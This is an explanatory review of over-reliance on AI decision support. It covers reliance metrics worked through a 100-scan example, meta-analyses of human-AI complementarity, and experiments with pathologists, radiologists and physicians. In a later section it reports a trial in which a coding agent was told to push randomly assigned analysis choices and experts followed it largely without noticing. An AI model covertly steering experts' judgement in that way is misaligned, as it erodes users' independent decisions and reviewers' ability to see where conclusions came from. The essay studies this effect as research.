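# Over-reliance on AI decision support, and what interpretable and user-tailored designs change

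## What decision support is and how reliance on it is measured

A decision support tool is software that gives a person a recommendation, a score or an analysis and leaves the final decision to that person. In a hospital, a program may mark part of a scan as a likely tumour, and a radiologist sees the mark and writes the diagnosis. In a personnel office, a program may score job applications, and a recruiter sees the scores and chooses whom to interview. Such tools are already common. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 figure that more than 55% of human resources leaders in the United States used predictive algorithms to help with hiring.

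Organisations keep a person in the decision partly for legal and ethical reasons and partly as a safeguard, so that someone can overrule the software when it is wrong. The safeguard works only if the person can recognise the software's errors. Over-reliance means following the software's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong advice and acting on the difference. Researchers measure reliance differently, so two papers can report quite different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

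### From control rooms to language models

This worry is older than machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Engineers automate the parts they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to monitor the process and step in when something abnormal happens. Operators who no longer run the plant by hand get out of practice, and hours of monitoring a process that runs normally are tiring. Because they must still handle rare emergencies, operators of automated plants need more training than before, though one might expect them to need less.

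Researchers who studied cockpits described a related problem called automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information or to miss what the system did not flag. Obeying a false alarm is an error of commission, while overlooking a fault because no alarm sounded is an error of omission. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when controllers worked manually throughout. Reliable equipment can make this worse, because people check a device less carefully the longer it has worked without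 fault.

Machine learning changed how decision aids fail. An autopilot or an alarm fails when something breaks or when it meets a condition its designers did not account for. A machine-learning model derives its rule from past cases and gives a best guess for every case, and some of those guesses are wrong even when the model works as designed. Its user therefore has to judge each piece of advice, whereas a pilot mostly had to watch for a rare breakdown.

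Language models make decision support even less structured, since users can ask questions in ordinary words and get composed answers. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conventional dashboard or a chat assistant built on a language model, and set them three increasingly complex manufacturing tasks. The assistant lowered reported mental workload and sped up the less demanding tasks. Both advantages shrank as the tasks got harder, and neither interface was consistently more accurate. There was no single recommendation to accept or reject, so the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. Their answers are statements of intention, which are a weak guide to behaviour, as the pilots with the engine alert showed.

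### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Trust is a person's attitude towards a tool, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's advice. Many papers have used the words interchangeably. Schoeffer and colleagues insist that they differ, since trust concerns the system as a whole and builds up over time, while reliance shows in each decision to follow a recommendation or override it. Trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A recruiter with two hundred files to review in one afternoon may follow scores she distrusts, and a doctor who trusts a program may still override it when he feels sure of his own reading of a case.

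A person can also express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Such a rating doesn't show whether the person would catch the system's errors. Questionnaires are still popular, and 20 of the 22 experiments used subjective measures alongside the behavioural ones.

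Most experimenters measure behaviour by asking for two answers. The participant judges a case alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. In the review, 20 of the 22 experiments worked this way at least in part. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a person who ended up agreeing with the AI changed their mind or already held that view. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first answer, because the score is on the screen when the file opens. They also object that a first answer can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the second answer towards it, so the procedure may alter the behaviour it is meant to record.

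### The measures, worked through 100 cases

In an invented example, a doctor answers yes or no on 100 scans, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The doctor alone is right on 70 scans and the AI alone on 80.

| First answers | Scans | What the doctor does after seeing the advice | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | Keeps the shared answer | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | Switches to the AI on 18 | 18 |
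| Only the doctor right | 12 | Resists the AI on 3 | 3 |
| Neither right | 8 | Keeps the shared wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

The doctor and the AI together get 79 scans right. A doctor who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would get 58 + 22 + 12 = 92 right. The other 8 would still be wrong, because the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer on them.

The usual measures of reliance come out as follows.

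| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answers differ | 27 ÷ 34 = 79% |
| Over-reliance rate, shared errors counted | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all wrong advice | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| Over-reliance rate, shared errors left out | right first answers given up for wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |
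| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 18 ÷ 22 = 82% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% |

The last two rows are the ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. They separate responses to good and bad advice, which the switch rate combines. This doctor takes good advice 82% of the time but resists bad advice only 25% of the time, a difference that the switch rate of 79% doesn't show.

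The two over-reliance rates differ only in whether they count the 8 shared errors, where the doctor reached the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing its advice and then kept it. The advice didn't change these answers, so someone measuring the AI's effect on the doctor's judgement should leave them out. Someone who regards the doctor as a safety check on the AI has a reason to count them, since the doctor failed to catch 17 of the AI's 20 errors. If the advice appears together with the scan, the doctor gives no first answer, so researchers can't separate shared errors from errors the advice caused and have to count both. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the older approach, which counts shared errors, and ten use Schemmer's, which excludes them. The other two follow a scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues that sorts cases by whether the technology's influence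 helped or harmed.

The formula in that review's appendix divides the 9 surrendered answers by all 34 disagreements, which gives yet another over-reliance rate for this doctor, 26%. Readers therefore need to check the denominators before comparing over-reliance rates between papers. The same appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, so its formulas need checking before use.

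Some judgements are numbers, such as a probability of illness or a sentence length, and then "switching" makes little sense. Researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

If a doctor first puts the chance of a tumour at 40%, the AI's estimate is 70% and the doctor settles on 61%, the weight is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement. The formula also doesn't include the correct answer, so the weight alone can't show whether people should have moved as far as they did.

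None of these rates is a threshold for excessive reliance. Figliè and colleagues list criteria that researchers have used to call reliance excessive, and the invented doctor meets the first of the three below but not the other two. The first is that people follow the AI more often than the AI is right. The doctor's final answer matches the advice on 93 scans, and the AI is right on 80, so this counts as over-reliance. The second is that people accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. The doctor's final answer matches 85% of the wrong suggestions and 95% of the right ones, so this does not count as over-reliance. The third is a stricter version of the second and covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Reliance is excessive if people give in to wrong advice when they were right more often than they accept right advice when they were wrong. The doctor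 gives in to wrong advice in 75% of such cases and accepts right advice in 82%, and so narrowly avoids over-reliance.

Schoeffer and colleagues adopt the comparison with the AI's accuracy, and then show that the rate of following the AI does not determine how accurate the final decisions are. The doctor overrode the AI on 7 scans. The final score would have been 87 if all 7 overrides had corrected an error, and 73 if all 7 had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In fact 3 were corrections and 4 were mistakes, so the pair finished one point below the AI. An experimenter who reports only that a new interface made people override the AI more often has therefore not shown that it improved their decisions. One who reports only improved accuracy may have done no more than persuade people to defer to an AI that is more accurate than they are.

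All of the truth-based measures also assume a right answer to compare with. A scan can be checked against a later biopsy, but a language model's open-ended text often has no single right answer, because it can be partly right, or useful to one reader and useless to another. Raees and Papangelis found that measures for such text are largely missing from the literature.

### When following wrong advice is rational

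A rate of over-reliance depends on outcomes that people could not see when they decided. Suppose our doctor knows the two track records, 80% for the AI and 70% for the doctor, and has no other information about a given scan. On the 34 scans where the two disagree, the AI is right 22 times, or 65% of the time. The doctor's best policy is therefore to follow the AI on all 34, which yields 80 right answers. But under that policy the doctor also gives up a right first answer for wrong advice on the other 12 scans. The measure that leaves out shared errors therefore puts over-reliance at 100%, even though no one could have decided better with that information.

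Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in the literature. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, experimenters naturally conclude that the person relied on the AI too little. Yet when they look at individual cases, they find that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, and they report too much reliance. Guo and colleagues build on Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's distinction between outcome-graded reliance, where each choice is judged by whether the advice proved correct, and strategy-graded reliance, where it is judged by what the person could expect at the time.

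Their framework compares real people with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same case, the same two recommendations and nothing more, and who draws the correct conclusions about which one is likelier to be right. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker takes the AI's answer. The appropriate level is whatever the imaginary decision-maker would choose, and over-reliance means exceeding it. Four scores then locate the loss:

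- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and never following it;
- the benchmark, the score of the imaginary decision-maker;
- the constrained benchmark, the best score that the imaginary decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did;
- the real person's score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, or the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Following it on the wrong cases produces the discrimination loss, which is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark to express each as a share of the possible gain from collaboration.

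Suppose that 14 of the 34 disagreements in the 100-scan example involve visibly blurred scans, and that the doctor is right on 9 of these and the AI on 5. On the other 20, which are sharp, the AI is right on 17 and the doctor on 3. A rational doctor would trust her own judgment on the blurred scans and the AI on the sharp ones, and would get 58 + 9 + 17 = 84 scans right. She would still follow wrong advice on 3 sharp scans and on the 8 scans where she and the AI make the same error. Her over-reliance rate by conventional measures would therefore be 25%, or 55% if the shared errors are counted, even though her reasoning was sound.

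The real doctor followed the AI on 27 disagreements, while the rational doctor follows it on 20. A doctor who follows the AI 27 times does best by following it on all the sharp scans and 7 of the blurred ones, which gives 82 correct answers on average. The real doctor got 79 right, 5 fewer than the rational doctor's 84. Following the AI too often accounts for 2 of those 5 lost answers, and following it on the wrong scans accounts for 3. Dividing each loss by 4, the difference between the rational doctor's 84 and the baseline of 80, gives normalised losses of 0.5 and 0.75. They add up to more than 1 because the doctor and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

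The doctor's 27 switches are too many if she could use blur as a clue. If all the scans looked equally sharp, she should have switched 34 times, so she relied on the AI too little. A fixed target for how often people should accept advice therefore makes sense only if it accounts for the information they have.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three experiments on earlier AI systems. In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Whenever the display included the AI's recommendation, participants would have done better by always following it, and the benchmark was only slightly higher than that baseline. Participants' own answers added little information to the AI's, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding a human-AI pair that does better than either alone.

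A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal rate, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. In a third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, a difference the original comparison of accuracy had not shown.

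These benchmarks have limitations. When every case is unique, nobody can work out from the data what a rational person could have known about it. Guo and colleagues' main results use an upper bound that treats the observed outcomes as known, which comes close to hindsight (the 92 in the scan example, not the 84) and inflates the discrimination loss. Their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases, but the exact size of the missed gain remains uncertain. The framework also treats each decision as a choice between two ready answers, which suits yes-or-no questions better than numerical estimates. The two losses are hard to address separately in practice, because an interface change that affects one will probably affect the other. The framework does handle unequal stakes well because it measures losses in payoffs, so a missed tumour can weigh more than a false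 alarm.

### How often the pair beats its better half

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the pair beat the AI, which is equivalent when the AI is the stronger of the two. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a property that a pair either has or lacks on a given task and set of cases, and adds that the joint answer need not match what either party first proposed. On a question with several options, the two can settle on one that neither had in mind, and switch rates cannot measure that kind of success.

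In the scan example, the pair scores 79, well above the doctor's 70 and just below the AI's 80. This pattern is typical of the experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Its automated successor, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. The paper reports results as of October 26, 2026. The newer analysis covers only generative AI, while the earlier one dealt mostly with older kinds of model, and hardly any studies appear in both.

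| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In both analyses, people perform moderately better with AI help than without it, but a person and an AI together perform worse on average than the better of the two alone.

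The results behind these averages vary widely. Sampling error accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, so some pairs clearly do achieve complementarity and others fall far short. The stricter comparison also rests on less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 total, from 54 experiments, come from studies that tested the AI by itself. Leaving out 8 outlying experiments shrinks the deficit from −0.35 to −0.20. In a check of the automated method, a second AI system agreed with 90% of sampled screening decisions and 83% of sampled inclusion decisions, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers it examined.

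*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the deficit might have been fading. The newer data do not continue that trend. Because they concern a different kind of AI, they cannot rule out that pairs working with the older kind had been improving, but they do not support the hope that more capable models would produce complementarity by themselves.

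In the 2024 analysis, the result depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was a gain of 0.19. That estimate, based on 34 effect sizes, could not be distinguished from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Almost all decision support involves choosing between fixed options.

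Relative skill mattered more. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, the pair beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. An experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This hypothesis fits the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues measured. As models improve, people will be better than the AI at fewer tasks, so pairing the two may help less often.

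The participants may be part of the explanation. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of 22 experiments relied on laypeople, mostly crowd workers hired online for small fees, and about a third simulated the AI instead of running one. Vaccaro and colleagues find that crowd workers tend to gain less from AI help than other participants do. They also link better results to dividing the labour, so that the person and the AI handle different parts of a task. In the standard design for decision support, both judge the whole case and the person chooses between the two judgments. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because studies that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

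Pairing a person with an AI can still be the right arrangement when the pair scores below the AI alone. Nearly all of these experiments measure average accuracy, which gives little weight to rare errors with severe consequences, such as a missed cancer. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person in such decisions may be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, provided the person catches those errors.

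## How a wrong recommendation becomes a wrong decision

Suppose a program reports that tumour cells make up 34% of the cells in a tissue sample, when the true share is 20%. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist accepts the program's figure, the laboratory will test a sample with too little tumour DNA, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong drug. The pathologist can stop this by saying she isn't sure, sticking to her own estimate, or working out later that something went wrong. The experiments below each test one of these responses, on different people and tasks.

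### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six hard questions about films in five experiments. The questions concerned small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and anyone could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some participants could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers, and the rates were then 44% without the model's answers and 3% with them.

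Experiments 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Experiment 4 also showed the model's answer whether or not people asked for it.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
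| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions than people who had only their own memory, but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as filling in blanks. They were also more confident. In experiment 2, with no money at stake, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

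Financial incentives helped a little. In experiment 2 the researchers explained the payment rule only once, and it made no detectable difference to how often people declined to answer. In experiment 3 they repeated it with every question, and the share of declined questions rose by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. People who stood to lose money also asked for advice less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and those with AI got more answers right. They would still have been better off without AI. At the average rates in experiment 3, a participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, compared with nothing for declining every question.

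Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants couldn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and someone who believes that chatbots are usually right has a good reason to pass on an answer instead of leaving a blank. Three newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often correct on all but the hardest question. The experiments show that people commit to an answer more readily when they have one in front of them. The researchers say it remains untested whether people commit too readily when the AI is mostly right.

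### The number pulls the estimate

People at work often can't decline to answer, and the pathologist in the example has to write down a percentage. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI system, a working cell detector, did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from datasets it had not seen in training.

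The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had first put a sample on the correct side of the 25% line moved it to the wrong side when the AI was wrong. The reverse happened 29 times, when correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong first estimate.

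The rate among correct first judgements that were followed by wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the denominator of that figure includes all the estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. But some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and no group did the second round without AI for comparison.

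On average, the final estimates lay about halfway between the expert's earlier figure and the AI's. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the expert's first figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The pathologist in the example would have said 20% by herself. If she sees the program's 34% and moves halfway towards it, she writes 27%, which is still on the wrong side of the decision threshold even though she rejected the program's number.

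The experts' shift towards the AI's number is a problem because it continued, to a lesser extent, on images where the AI was inaccurate. A weight near one half is not in itself a sign of bias and can be sensible, since two equally good and independent judges should roughly average their estimates. The measures also somewhat overstate the AI's influence, because the AI and the expert look at the same tissue. A second estimate made without help would also tend to land near the AI's number whenever that number was about right.

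Time pressure did not make reversals more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in these cases was larger, at 28 percentage points compared with 19. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few reversals. The AI's weight also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48. They note that pressure in real laboratories comes from a pile of cases and seldom from a countdown.

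### What experience protects against

In the same study, experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Reliance, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step experience scale, which ran from under 5 years in the job to over 15. That is a small protection against wrong recommendations, and only two participants were in the least experienced group.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of experience more directly. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed with each one a grade that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggested grades were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

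| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded 45.5% of the images correctly, about twice the rate of the others. That figure is rough because only five radiologists were in the very experienced group. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of these images the radiologists would have misgraded alone. The researchers also simulated the errors, and may have chosen ones that a real system would seldom make. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs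 follow-up and not as a demonstrated effect.

Skilled people may even have more to lose from relying on decision support. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment with 50 professional mammography readers and an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. A likely reason is that they could find cancers on their own that the software left unmarked, but took the missing mark as reassurance.

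A 20-hour course in AI literacy did not prevent faulty chatbot advice from impairing physicians' reasoning in a randomized trial described by NEJM Clinician. All 44 physicians had completed the course. They worked through six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on each. Half received error-free suggestions, and half received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and the group with faulty advice reasoned significantly worse. In their 2025 preprint of the trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported average scores of about 85% with sound advice and 73% with faulty advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether faulty advice would have lowered untrained physicians' scores more.

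### Why later evidence doesn't correct the error

Suppose the pathologist has written 27% and the laboratory's test finds no mutation. The patient may not have the mutation, or the sample may contain too little tumour for the test to detect it. Nothing in the result shows that the number was wrong, so the error goes uncorrected.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians a much better chance to learn than this. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless in both experiments. In experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients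 recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In experiment 2, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| | Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 1, "barely sensitive" | Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | Experiment 2, "barely sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
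| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 70 | 51 | 68 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and afterwards believed that experience had confirmed them. In experiment 1, they withheld an effective drug from almost half of the patients with the unfavourable label. In experiment 2, they believed that a drug with no effect worked.

The label could seem correct because physicians treated more of the patients it favoured. In experiment 1, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "barely sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would get better, only because more of the first group got the drug. To detect this, a physician has to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but only about three patients with the favourable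 label were untreated. In experiment 2, the recovery rates were equal, but a physician would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and only about 8 "barely sensitive" ones. A physician who counted only recoveries after treatment would conclude that the label was right.

Vinas and colleagues found some support for this account. In three of the four cases, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it higher, though a correlation can't prove which caused which. Physicians' views of AI mattered less than the researchers had predicted. In experiment 1, neither their attitudes to AI in general nor how reliable they found this system detectably affected how often they gave the drug.

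The physicians, recruited through a survey platform, had no medical history, second test or colleague to consult, and no reason to suspect that the AI was unproven. The experiments also had no comparison group that received the same labels from another source. The same team had found the same pattern in two earlier experiments with members of the public, using labels that were not attributed to AI. The failure to learn may therefore have little to do with AI itself. A label from a textbook or a senior colleague might have the same effect, although software can attach one to every patient in a hospital.

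### When the advice has no right answer

Much professional work depends on choices with more than one defensible answer. Over-reliance in the usual sense doesn't occur in these choices, because there is no error to accept. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the common assumption that an AI agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomized trial of that assumption with its own coding agent. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the trial in full.

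Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend or end an advisory service for its farms. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices they had to make in the analysis. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could adjust for differences in the farms' output or compare changes over time. They could assess all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and they could weight farms by production or count each one equally.

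For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, but the participants did not know this. The researchers instructed the agent to make the best honest case for that option. They also told it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on the German AI news site KIberblick.

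Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no influence. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. When participants already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched to its option 60% of the time. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives.

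The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But earlier choices, such as how to measure success and which farms to count, determine much of the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's assigned leanings on those choices, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

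The participants' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of the influence, because they were asked for reasons, and a person who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as a reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, a reviewer who reads the justification can't tell how much of the judgement came from the analyst. The Transmitter describes a similar result in an experiment without AI, where manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the estate agents largely denied it while the students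 admitted it.

A hidden leaning that changes from one user to the next is artificial, but an agent can lean consistently without being assigned a side. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same agent, their analyses may agree because the agent made the same choices each time, and readers may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

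In the same trial, serious flaws of method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But the coin flips decided only what the agent favoured. The analysts without AI had chosen to work without it, and they may have differed from the others in skill, practice with the tools or effort. So the comparison can't show how much of the gap the AI caused, although a gap this large makes it plausible that the agent prevented some mistakes. Even then, it could have steered choices that correct code doesn't settle, such as whether to measure yield per hectare.

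The study has other limits. The researchers instructed the agent to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary assistant. All participants did the same task with synthetic data in a field they didn't know, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. None of this easily explains the gap between 86% and 50%, but people who know their subject well may resist the agent more often.

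### Lawsuits and lost practice

Outside the laboratory, a doctor also has to think about what happens if the decision turns out badly. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. With no AI involved, 56% sided against the radiologist in the bleed case and 65% in the cancer case. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had overruled it, the figures were 73% and 79%. When the AI had missed it too, they were 50% and 64%. Jurors were therefore more likely to side against a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI, but agreeing with a mistaken one gave no clear protection.

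A radiologist who is unsure about an alarm therefore has a reason to accept it. Accepting a false alarm probably means another scan for the patient, while dismissing a true one may mean that a jury hears about the warning. This creates an incentive to over-rely on alarms in particular. In a similar study about treatment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) found that people judged a physician more kindly for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice brought no comparable benefit. Both studies used imagined cases, so they show what doctors might reasonably fear, but not how often courts find against doctors or whether the fear changes what doctors do.

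Loss of skill, which Bainbridge described in plant operators, takes effect more slowly. The most discussed medical evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only examinations done without AI, from before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

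van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can depress unaided performance. That is too strong. The two groups consisted of different patients at different times, and no comparable centre without AI served as a control. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload, could account for part of the drop. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal for these reasons. Even if the AI did cause the drop, the study can't say whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just looking less carefully on days without the help they had got used to. It didn't test whether they had become worse at spotting the AI's mistakes either.

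### Could the experiments themselves produce the effect?

A sceptic might say that these results reflect the experiments more than how people behave at work, because participants click through dozens of invented cases with nothing at stake and eventually accept whatever is on the screen in order to finish.

The length of the task can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the film experiments answered six questions, the physicians with the faulty chatbot had six cases, and Anthropic's analysts had a single project with five decisions, which resembles ordinary work much more than a series of trials does. All three studies found large effects. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues were the longest, but each of the 60 patients was also a chance to learn that the labels were wrong.

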